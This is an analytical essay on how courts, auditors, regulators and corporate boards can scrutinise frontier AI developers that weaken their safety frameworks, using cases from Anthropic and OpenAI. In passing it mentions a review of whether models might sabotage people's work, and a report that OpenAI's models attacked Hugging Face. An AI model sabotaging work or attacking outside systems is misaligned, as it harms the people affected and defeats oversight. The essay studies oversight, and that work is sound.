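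A 2025 ruling shows how the EU courts can review disputed science. The Commission had classified some powder forms of titanium dioxide, a white pigment, as a suspected carcinogen, following the opinion of a committee at the European Chemicals Agency. The committee relied on a study of rats that had breathed in the dust, and it mattered whether the dust had simply overloaded their lungs. The committee's calculation used the density of individual particles and did not properly account for the particles clumping together, which makes them take up more room. The General Court annulled the classification. The Court of Justice thought the General Court had gone too far into the science in places, but it upheld the annulment because the committee had left out a relevant factor.

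Applied to AI, these cases would require the AI Office to have staff or advisers who understood the particular risk, and to check the developer's evidence for gaps. A cybersecurity specialist's approval of a prediction about biological weapons, for example, would not be enough. But the AI Office could meet its duty to give reasons with a thorough account of the developer's evidence and still adopt the developer's assumptions without noticing them. A judge who lacked the expertise to spot those assumptions would probably miss them too.

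The courts may also never hear the case. A developer can sue if the AI Office rejects its reasons and takes action, but it has no reason to sue if the Office accepts them. An outsider usually has to show that the decision affects them directly and individually, which public-interest groups rarely manage. A member state's government can sue without meeting that condition, but it would have to know about the change and be willing to take the Commission to court. If the AI Office reads a change log and does nothing, there may be no decision for anyone to challenge. The Office could fix part of this by publishing a short, reasoned decision, with security details removed, whenever it accepts a significant weakening.

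## Independent auditors

With the developer's consent, an independent auditor can read internal records and interview staff without a lawsuit or a regulator's order. It may therefore learn more than most outsiders could about why the developer weakened a safeguard. But the developer usually chooses the auditor, pays it and helps set the scope of the audit. In most planned audits, the auditor would also assess whether the company followed its safety framework, which is a different question from whether it had good reasons for changing it.

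### Following a framework and changing it

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compliance reviews, which check whether a company is following its framework, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to control the risks.

A compliance review takes the framework as given. An auditor who visited Anthropic in June 2025 would have compared its security with the new footnote, which no longer covered some insiders. The auditor could also have confirmed that the board approved the change and that the company published it. Anthropic might well have passed even if its argument that those insiders added little risk was weak.

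Such a review could still have determined whether Anthropic's security met the old standard before the company changed it, which was one of Greenblatt's main questions. The auditor would have had to check security in each period against the wording in force at the time. An auditor contracted to review only the current version would not have checked compliance with the old one.

Vague commitments are harder to audit. Homewood and colleagues suggest that the company, or a firm it hires, could first translate its framework into specific controls that an auditor can mark as present or absent. This makes the results more consistent, but it lets the company interpret its own promises. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, OpenAI could have written a control that required the extra safeguards only for models with long-range autonomy. An auditor who checked only that control would have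 missed the disagreement about what the framework meant. Auditors should therefore compare the controls with the published framework.

### Testing the model and testing the argument

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading developers, distinguishes confirmatory assessments from robustness assessments. In a confirmatory assessment, outsiders examine the developer's own work. They may rerun its tests, check whether the tests measure the right thing, or conduct what the forum calls a holistic review, tracing the developer's reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion. In a robustness assessment, outsiders use their own methods, for example by trying to break a safeguard.

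Of these, a holistic review is the closest to judging a justification, though robustness assessments sound more demanding. The forum lists flaws that reviewers should look for, such as treating a lack of evidence as proof of safety, using data selectively, and being too confident about what attackers cannot do. The last flaw fairly describes Greenblatt's worry about the footnote. The forum is discussing decisions about models, but a reviewer could examine a change to a framework in the same way.

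A holistic review relies on documents, though, and the forum acknowledges that these describe how a safeguard should work rather than how it actually works. If hundreds of people could reach the model weights, a reviewer might find Anthropic's logic sound without learning about that access. A robustness test of the company's internal security could help reveal it.

The forum also recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary". That is a sensible way to protect secrets, but it is risky if the developer alone decides what is necessary.

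### Four levels of assurance

Two audits with the same favorable conclusion can deserve very different amounts of trust, depending on how much each auditor checked for itself. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What it takes on trust | What it could conclude | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Mainly one system, from the outside, for a few weeks or months, plus a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | It found no glaring problems with that system | $300,000 to $600,000 |
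| AAL-2 (moderate) | Several systems, decision records and staff in several departments, for months | That its samples are representative and nobody is deceiving it | The company did what it said in the areas sampled | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 (high) | Any system, record or decision, for years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has not hidden a major training run | Several million dollars a year |
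| AAL-4 (very high) | The same, with continuous checks on hardware and surprise inspections | That nobody has found an entirely new way to cheat | The company is keeping to its limits, even if it has tried to evade them | Several million dollars a year |

The levels can be read as degrees of deference on questions of fact. At AAL-1 the auditor accepts the company's statements largely at face value. At AAL-2 it gathers its own evidence but still assumes good faith, so it might catch carelessness or cherry-picked test results but not determined fraud. At AAL-3 it would detect most concealment, and at AAL-4 it would come close to establishing the facts from scratch.

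An AAL-1 audit of Claude Opus 4 would have been almost useless for judging the insider footnote, because testing a model doesn't show who can steal it. Brundage and colleagues warn that a company may protect its public product well but its stored weights badly, so an accurate audit of the product can still mislead. An AAL-2 auditor could have read the records of the decision, interviewed the security team and checked who had access to a sample of systems. AAL-2 is probably the lowest level worth paying for when a developer makes a change like this one.

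Even at AAL-2, the auditor depends on employees to speak frankly. Homewood and colleagues note that staff may fear retaliation or expect that speaking up will change nothing. A successful release may also make their shares more valuable. The company also has a reason to discourage candor, since a record that it knew about a danger and did nothing could help someone sue it for negligence. If it hires a law firm as its reviewer, attorney-client privilege might keep the findings out of court.

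An auditor can reach a high assurance level without closely testing the company's reasons. An AAL-4 auditor could establish exactly how many employees were able to copy the weights, then accept Anthropic's view that their access added little risk. Greenblatt, by contrast, had only the published facts but did not defer to the company's reasoning at all. An audit report should therefore state its assurance level and list the judgments the auditor accepted without testing.

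In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-year. AAL-3 and AAL-4 depend on technology that is not ready. An AAL-3 auditor would need a trustworthy account of how the company had used its computing power, to rule out hidden training runs, and a safe way to study the inside of a model. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one tool for studying models this way, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. AAL-4 would add logs that reveal tampering and physical tests of the chips, and governments would probably have to take part. Brundage and colleagues guessed that AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

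Finding qualified people is another obstacle. Homewood and colleagues compared six kinds of firm that might do compliance reviews. They rated the Big Four accounting firms highly for reviewing compliance and handling secrets, but poorly for knowledge of AI. Organizations that test frontier models, such as METR and Apollo Research, know AI well but had never done a compliance review. Pairing the two is the obvious solution, though each might then blame the other for anything they missed.

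Giving an auditor deep access adds another insider who could cause a security breach. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. If a developer has just decided that it cannot protect its weights from some of its own staff, it should be especially careful about giving outsiders the same access.

### What developers have promised and tried

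Few developers had promised much outside scrutiny by the end of 2025. When Stelling and colleagues scored twelve safety frameworks that December, G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, received 90% for external review. Anthropic received 75%, OpenAI 50% and several others 10%, though a company could score well without having completed an audit. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors, so an outside auditor at those companies might have no internal one to work with.

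Anthropic promised to commission a review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its policy's main procedural commitments. An auditor could have confirmed that the right people approved the footnote without assessing whether their reasons were good.

The company went further when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, saying that in some circumstances outside experts would see its risk reports with few or no redactions and publicly assess its reasoning. This is much closer to a review of the company's reasons for weakening a commitment. But a risk report explains why the company thinks its models are safe enough, and it might mention a change to the framework only briefly.

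METR had already done a similar review. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on whether the models it had deployed by that summer, chiefly Claude Opus 4, might sabotage people's work in ways that led to a catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR read the unredacted report and published a review in October. It agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence, and it suggested improvements for future reports.

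METR could therefore accept a conclusion without accepting all the reasons for it. A court applying hard-look review might have sent such a decision back for a better explanation, whereas METR could only publish its doubts. The two organizations agreed about the overall risk, so the pilot also did not show what would happen if a reviewer thought a model was too dangerous to keep in use.

### Illinois and the White House accord

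Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028 under SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* as the first state law to do so. The law also sets requirements for access and for keeping and publishing the results, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* (2026). The coalition, an advocacy group that commented on the bill's wording, describes such auditors' work as verifying safety protocols and legal compliance, which sounds more like a compliance review than an adequacy review.

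An annual audit could also come too late. It might not have reached Anthropic until months after the May 2025 change. Brundage and colleagues propose adding reviews after major changes, such as a new release or a serious incident. Weakening a safety commitment should also trigger a review, preferably before the change takes effect.

At the federal level, auditing depends on a voluntary promise. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to set up internal controls on their models and a team to check them. They also agreed to have an external auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work, and to have a board committee oversee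 the arrangement.

The accord originally gave no dates. After a December 3 meeting, the White House announced that the companies would hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by January 31, 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by the January date.

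The order of these deadlines is odd, because each company may hire its auditor a month before it settles the standards for the controls the auditor will check. An auditor already under contract could press for stricter standards, but it might also help write them and then have to judge its own work. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

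*Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", while House Speaker Mike Johnson described its commitments as voluntary. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, but a company that falsely told the public it had an independent auditor could still face a deception claim.

The accord also does not establish who counts as an auditor. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of a firm that sells AI audits complains that it does not define auditors' qualifications, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm would benefit from stricter rules, but she is right about the omissions. Homewood and colleagues describe a "minimalist" review in which an accounting firm examines documents such as organization charts and board minutes, and the company announces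 only that a review took place. Such a review would reveal little about whether any control works, but a company might present it as meeting its promise.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. This pressure may be greater when the auditor is small and one developer provides much of its income. Homewood and colleagues point out that auditors also have reputations to protect, so it is unclear how much this conflict of interest matters in practice.

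The best evidence comes from factories in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the state of Gujarat. The state required plants with high potential to pollute to have private auditors measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

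The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the existing system. For the other, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. A second team remeasured a sample of the emissions to catch false readings, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the existing system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), but the researchers' own measurements put the figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings clustered just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new rules, so a lack of skill alone does not explain the false reports under the old one.

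The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, a modest improvement. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk from the regulator once it received accurate reports. An honest audit of an AI developer might have less effect if nobody could act on it.

The experiment shows that changing how auditors are chosen and paid can make their reports much more honest. But the researchers introduced most of the changes together, so it is hard to tell how much each one mattered. In an AI audit, a second team could repeat an auditor's count of the employees with access to model weights, just as the researchers remeasured emissions, but it could not check a value judgment that way.

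Gujarat's plants also had to let their auditors in, and the state set the limits they were audited against. A frontier developer writes its own framework and can often refuse access. METR does not charge developers for its evaluations, which removes one source of pressure, but it still needs their permission to see unreleased models and confidential documents. It could lose that access by being too critical, or at least worry that it might.

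Random assignment would also be harder, because few organizations can audit a frontier developer and some of them have already worked for one. A regulator could still pick at random from three qualified firms. A central fund should be affordable. If the accord's six companies each paid $1 million a year for an AAL-2 audit, the fund would have $6 million a year. For a developer at California's revenue threshold of $500 million, the fee would be 0.2% of revenue. Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay at AAL-3, but the evidence from Gujarat is a good reason to start at a lower level.

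### Who audits the auditors

Financial auditing shows why someone should check the auditors' work. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's largest accounting firms, had a valuable reputation to protect but still approved the accounts of the energy company Enron, and it collapsed after Enron's fraud came to light. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects and can punish the auditors of public companies. In 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023, its staff found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board deliberately inspects many riskier audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower.

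Brundage and colleagues want a similar nonprofit for AI. It would set standards for auditors, subject to final government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. An inspector could check a sample of audits to see whether the evidence supported the conclusions and whether the auditor had questioned the company's reasons or merely repeated them.

Some states have begun to build parts of a system for overseeing AI auditors. The Transparency Coalition reports that California's SB 813 asks a state agency to convene groups to develop standards for AI auditors, while AB 1405 creates a public registry and bars unregistered firms from offering AI audits. Virginia has told a legislative commission to study licensing. A registry would identify the auditors, but it would improve their work only if the state could remove bad auditors.

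Developers have proposed a body with wider powers, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that writes and enforces rules for US brokers. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join and fund it, and it can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves most of FINRA's rules and can review its disciplinary decisions.

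In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for a US-led body of this kind to vet frontier models before release and slow the industry down if necessary (Constantin, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, 2026). The Trump administration was considering a similar plan that month, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). In September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

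Supporters think such a body could have expertise that the government lacks. The law professor Kevin Frazier argues that existing government systems are not suited to detecting the risks of advanced models or judging developers' safeguards (Legal Theory Blog, *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026). In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), Gadinis prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator under the White House's control. An independent reviewer would face less of the political pressure that CAISI faces, but it could face more pressure from the industry.

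Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…*, draws the opposite lesson from finance and would give self-regulatory bodies a narrow role, leaving the main oversight to public authorities. This seems right for weakened safeguards in particular, because an industry body would be least reliable when all its members wanted to drop the same expensive safeguard. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers already judge acceptable risk by what their competitors do, which could lower standards across the industry.

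The Constitution may also limit the power of a private body. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC reviewed the decision. The court thought Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that a private body could not put a firm out of business without government review. Letting a private auditor block a developer's main product could raise the same objection.

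A FINRA for AI would therefore probably need a public agency above it. That agency would need enough expertise to judge a weakened safeguard for itself. Otherwise, it could defer to a body that had already deferred to the developer, as the EU courts might with the AI Office.

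## Corporate boards

A board of directors can examine management's reasons for weakening a safeguard before the change takes effect, and can refuse the change if it thinks it is a bad idea. If the board approves the change, a court may later review that decision, but it will mostly consider whether the directors were honest, informed and free of conflicts when they made it.

### Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

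Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must, under Delaware law, balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, describes that benefit as developing AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

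Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to help balance these interests. Three lawyers who advised on the Trust explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023) that it would gain the power to elect a majority of the board over time. The trustees own no shares in the company and receive none of its profits, as Anthropic noted when former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke joined them in 2026.

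The board only has to consult the Trust before it changes the safety policy. But the trustees have gained other powers. Since April 2026 Anthropic has had to brief them regularly. They can ask for an outside review of a risk report, and the company needs their approval for its choice of reviewer. According to GovAI, both the board and the Trust must also approve the risk report if Anthropic goes ahead with a model partly because it adds little to the risk that other developers already create. The trustees' veto comes from the policy itself, so the board could apparently remove it by amending the policy after consulting them.

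The Trust has more influence through its power to elect and remove directors, but it has used that power slowly. When the board approved the insider footnote in May 2025, the Trust had elected only one of its four members. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in early October 2026 the Trust was entitled to fill four of the seven seats but had left one empty. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. If the three directors elected by the Trust had opposed weakening a safeguard and the other three had supported it, he could have approved the change with his tie-breaking vote, even though he is also responsible for proposing changes to the policy.

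The share filing also gives the seven co-founders joint ownership of a single Class F share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters, including the election of directors the Trust does not choose. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, adds that the share's votes will be cast in proportion to the public's votes if most founders cannot agree. The share will disappear once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Until then, public stockholders could not force the company to restore a safeguard, or to drop one for the sake of profit, which they are probably more likely to attempt.

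The Trust's control is less secure than its majority suggests. Employees will receive a class of stock that votes on a few matters, and Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that employees and the founders can together overrule the Trust. The agreement that governs the Trust is not public, as loops points out, so outsiders cannot see all the conditions under which the trustees might lose their powers.

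Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* names its two members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The Trust elected both. A drug company's chief executive knows a great deal about defending safety evidence to a regulator, but neither man specializes in AI or computer security.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

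OpenAI's equivalent, the Safety and Security Committee, has stronger technical credentials. Its chair, Zico Kolter, heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, and Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, joined in 2024. That September, OpenAI said company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests for major releases, and that the committee could delay a release until its concerns were resolved.

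The committee gained firmer backing in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation under the control of a nonprofit foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have challenged the plan, because they supervise charities. They let it proceed after OpenAI made several undertakings:

- The committee belongs to the foundation, and it can require safeguards or halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.
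- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider stockholders' profits.
- Kolter sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. He may attend the company's board meetings and see the safety information its directors receive.
- The Delaware attorney general receives advance notice of significant changes to corporate governance.

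The committee can act even when a model is within the thresholds of OpenAI's safety framework, so OpenAI cannot limit the committee's power by weakening the framework. But OpenAI does not need the committee's approval before making such a change. Under the April 2025 version of the framework, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation and company leaders decide. The committee can then review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The notice to Delaware probably would not cover such a change, since a new threshold for dangerous capabilities is not really a change in corporate governance.

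The foundation's independence is also limited. When the restructuring took effect, every foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI promised that within a year at least two foundation directors would have no seat on it.

### Board committees under the White House accord

The September 2026 accord would extend board oversight to all six signatories. It calls for an independent board-level committee to review internal progress reports on the company's controls, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball). Stan reports that the committees are supposed to review compliance at the meetings the companies aim to hold by the end of January.

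A committee that reviews compliance might never discuss whether a weaker control is a good idea, and one that depends on progress reports will see what management decided to report. Directors' independence also varies by company. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so even a director with no other tie to him needs his support to stay on the board.

### Has a board ever refused?

There is no public record of a board or oversight committee blocking a frontier developer's plan to weaken its safety framework. Directors deliberate in private, so a block could have gone unreported, and management may drop a proposal that it expects them to reject. In November 2025 Kolter told the Associated Press that his committee could ask for delays, but he declined to say whether it had ever stopped a release or demanded changes, citing confidentiality.

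The best-documented example of a director checking a safety claim is older and concerns a release. The journalist Keach Hagey reports that in late 2022 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the board that a joint safety panel with Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for proof and found that the panel had approved only one. She didn't need technical expertise to ask for the paperwork.

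A year later the board dismissed Altman, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats. A law firm that investigated for the new board attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and found that worries about product safety had not caused it. Even so, the episode suggests that a board's legal authority may give it little real power if employees and investors side with management.

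### How courts treat a board's decision

Under the business judgment rule, a court will not set aside an informed, disinterested decision that a board made in good faith just because it turned out badly or because the judge would have chosen differently.

Directors do have to inform themselves. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, had been grossly negligent in approving the company's sale. They had approved it at a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute talk by the chief executive and without reading the agreement. The state's legislature responded by letting companies exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness. Most large companies have done so, so a board that acted as Trans Union's did would probably pay nothing today.

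Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on officers' reports about matters within the officers' expertise. Deference can then compound, as it can between the AI Office and the EU courts. For example, the directors might accept the security team's opinion that some insiders add little risk, and a judge might accept the directors' decision because they consulted the security team, even if nobody outside management has tested the opinion.

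### The duty to monitor

The business judgment rule covers a board's decisions, but a different duty applies when a board fails to pay attention. In *Caremark* (1996), stockholders of a healthcare company sued its directors after illegal payments to doctors cost the company about $250 million. Chancellor William Allen approved a modest settlement because he thought the directors would probably have won. But he wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them important information. They are liable if they make no such effort, or if they have a system and consciously ignore its warnings. Ordinary carelessness is not enough, and few plaintiffs succeed.

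*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that a suit over this duty can still survive a motion to dismiss. Blue Bell, a Texas company that made little besides ice cream, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received alarming test results for years. The board had no food safety committee and no regular time to discuss the subject, and its minutes recorded no discussion of the warnings. Blue Bell pointed out that it had followed food regulations and that managers discussed operations with the board. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed anyway, because food safety was "mission critical" to the company and the board had apparently made no effort to monitor it.

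Two years later a Delaware judge reached a similar conclusion about Boeing, whose 737 MAX had crashed twice within five months and killed 346 people. Nobody on the board had specific responsibility for aircraft safety, and management discussed it with the board only when it chose to. After the first crash, the directors accepted management's assurance that the plane was safe. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to the company. Both courts ruled before any trial and assumed, as courts do at that stage, that the stockholders' allegations were true.

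A frontier developer's board would struggle to argue that catastrophic risk is not mission critical. The boards of Anthropic and OpenAI are already better protected from liability than those of Blue Bell and Boeing were, because they have safety committees that meet. But the duty is to have a system for monitoring, so a committee could hear regular reports, approve every change that management proposed, and still satisfy it.

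Courts have also been reluctant to apply *Caremark* to risks that involve no broken law. Russian hackers broke into the software company SolarWinds and used its product to reach its customers. Stockholders alleged that the board had not discussed cybersecurity for more than two years before the attack became known. In 2022 a Delaware judge dismissed their suit. He thought the board's oversight sounded poor, but the stockholders had not shown that the directors acted in bad faith or that the company had violated a law on cybersecurity. A suit over stolen model weights could fail for the same reasons.

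Under California's SB 53, directors who ignored repeated warnings that the company was breaking its published framework would now be ignoring warnings of a legal violation, the kind of failure *Caremark* covers best. The law would still not help a stockholder who objected to an open and lawful weakening of the framework. It may even give a board worried about liability a reason to approve one, since the company cannot violate a commitment it has withdrawn.

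### Section 365 and public benefit corporations

Section 365 of Delaware's corporation law further protects Anthropic's directors. When they balance profit against the public benefit, the law treats them as having met their duties if their decision was informed and disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

The section therefore lets a board decide either way. Anthropic's directors could keep an expensive safeguard and tell angry investors that they had given more weight to the public benefit, or drop it and say that a successful company does more for humanity. A court would probably uphold either decision.

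Members of the public have no claim, because under section 365 directors owe them no duty on account of their interest in the public benefit. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement, and they must together own at least 2% of the company or, at a listed company, $2 million of stock if that is less. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL mentions, 2% of Anthropic would cost $30 billion. Going public would cut the required stake to $2 million, which a small group of worried investors could afford. They would still have to show that the directors were uninformed or conflicted, or that the decision was absurd.

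OpenAI's undertakings are stricter than section 365 because they require its directors to ignore profit when making safety decisions. Directors who approved a weaker safeguard to meet a launch date would be relying on an improper factor, much as an agency does when it relies on a factor Congress did not intend it to consider. The two attorneys general are the obvious people to enforce the undertakings, and they do not need to own stock to do so.

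### The difference from hard-look review

The table compares these standards with the hard-look review that NHTSA failed in the seatbelt case.

| Standard | What the court examines | Who can sue | What they must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-look review | An agency's reasons and evidence | People or groups the decision harms | A serious gap in the reasoning |
| Business judgment rule | How the directors reached a decision | Stockholders, usually on the company's behalf | A conflict of interest, bad faith or gross negligence |
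| *Caremark* | Whether the board tried to monitor a major risk | Stockholders, on the company's behalf | Bad faith, such as making no effort or ignoring known warnings |
| Section 365 | How the directors balanced profit and other interests | Stockholders with 2% of the company, or $2 million of listed stock if less | An uninformed or conflicted decision, or one nobody sensible would make |

Under the standard for corporate boards, Anthropic's directors would probably win a challenge to the insider footnote if they had read a reasonable briefing and asked some questions, even if nobody had mentioned the alternative of reducing access to the weights. An agency that overlooked such an obvious alternative would be at serious risk of losing under the standard for agencies.

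A suit on the company's behalf belongs to the company, so a stockholder who wants to bring one must also first show that the board cannot be trusted to decide whether to sue. That usually means showing that at least half the directors have a conflict of interest or face a substantial risk of liability.

Unlike most critics of a developer, stockholders can ask to inspect company records if they have a credible reason to suspect wrongdoing. The Blue Bell and Boeing plaintiffs used this right to obtain board minutes, and in both cases the judges treated the absence of a subject from the minutes as a sign that the board had not discussed it. A 2025 amendment mostly limits inspections to formal papers such as minutes and board presentations, but those would show what Anthropic's directors knew about the footnote and whether anyone mentioned the coming release of Claude Opus 4.

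### What directors hear, and what internal audit would add

Directors have a right to see nearly everything in the company, but they work part-time and may not know what to ask for. Blue Bell's managers told the board good news about food safety but withheld bad test results. Toner has said that OpenAI's board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. According to Duball, The New York Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had ignored employees' security concerns months before its models attacked Hugging Face. A committee that hears only from executives may never learn of such concerns.

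In March 2026 Anthropic published a policy that gives employees more ways to report possible breaches of the company's safety policy and lets them ask about one informally. But an employee who thinks a proposed change to the safety policy is unwise has no breach to report.

Internal audit would give the board its own source of information. It is a team that checks how well a company manages its risks and reports to the board instead of to the managers it checks. Most listed companies have one. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe how it could work at an AI developer. A chief audit executive proposes a plan based on the company's main risks, and the board approves it. The auditors can then examine three things:

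- the model, including whether tests of its dangerous capabilities are valid;
- the systems around it, such as access controls, logs and the protection of model weights;
- the governance of the company, including who decides on a release and what they know when they decide.

To review the insider footnote, the board would have needed audits of both Anthropic's systems and its governance. The systems audit could have counted the employees who could reach the weights and checked whether the company would notice someone copying them. The governance audit could have checked whether the security team agreed with the change and whether the directors heard the team's view. Gomez and colleagues rate governance audits as the cheapest and least disruptive kind, but warn that they can fail to reflect the actual state of a company's technology. The credit agency Equifax, for example, had risk registers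 and written procedures in 2017 but failed to patch a known flaw, which hackers used to steal data.

Timing would be a problem because high-risk areas usually get an audit only once a year, and a fast-growing developer can change a lot in that time. Gomez and colleagues note that Anthropic doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025, so a count of people with access could soon be out of date. They also describe rapid reviews, which give a limited answer within six to eight weeks. Anthropic published version 2.1 of its policy just over six weeks before it replaced the insider exception, so a rapid review would have had to start almost immediately after version 2.1 took effect to finish before the change. A board could avoid this problem by refusing to consider a weaker safeguard until it had an audit report.

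Internal auditors are still employees, and outsiders may see their work as the company reviewing itself. Auditors from the safety team might have to review controls they helped design, so Gomez and colleagues discuss a cooling-off period. They favor keeping a chief audit executive inside the company, bringing in outside specialists for particular audits, and letting only internal staff see the most sensitive material. The EU's Code of Practice may push developers in this direction. It requires signatories to make the board or an equivalent body responsible for assurance that their risk management is adequate, though signatories can choose how to provide that assurance.

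Auditors mostly establish facts and test controls. They could tell Anthropic's directors that 200 people were able to copy the weights, but the directors would still have to decide whether that was too many.

### How far to trust a board

No outside reviewer described so far can step in as early as a board with as much access and authority. Anthropic's directors could have read the security team's files in April 2025, questioned its members and told management to wait. A court would have taken years, and most auditors could only have written a report.

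The case against relying on a board is that its directors may want the commitment weakened. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, both sit on the board, and she chairs it. Lichtenberg reports that each co-founder owns about 240 million shares and that 846.8 million shares make up about 5% of the company. That implies a stake of roughly 1.4% each, worth around $21 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Even after giving away the 80% they have pledged, each would keep about $4 billion. Under section 365, owning stock does not by itself make a director conflicted about the balance between profit and public benefit. That rule is reasonable because most directors own stock, but nobody outside the company has to defer to a person with that much at stake.

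Independent directors have less to gain, and the trustees have no shares. Their more common problem is that they cannot evaluate what the company tells them. A board could reduce both problems by letting only directors who are not employees decide whether to weaken a safeguard, and by giving them a budget to hire their own security expert. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on a carefully chosen outside expert, just as it protects those who rely on management.
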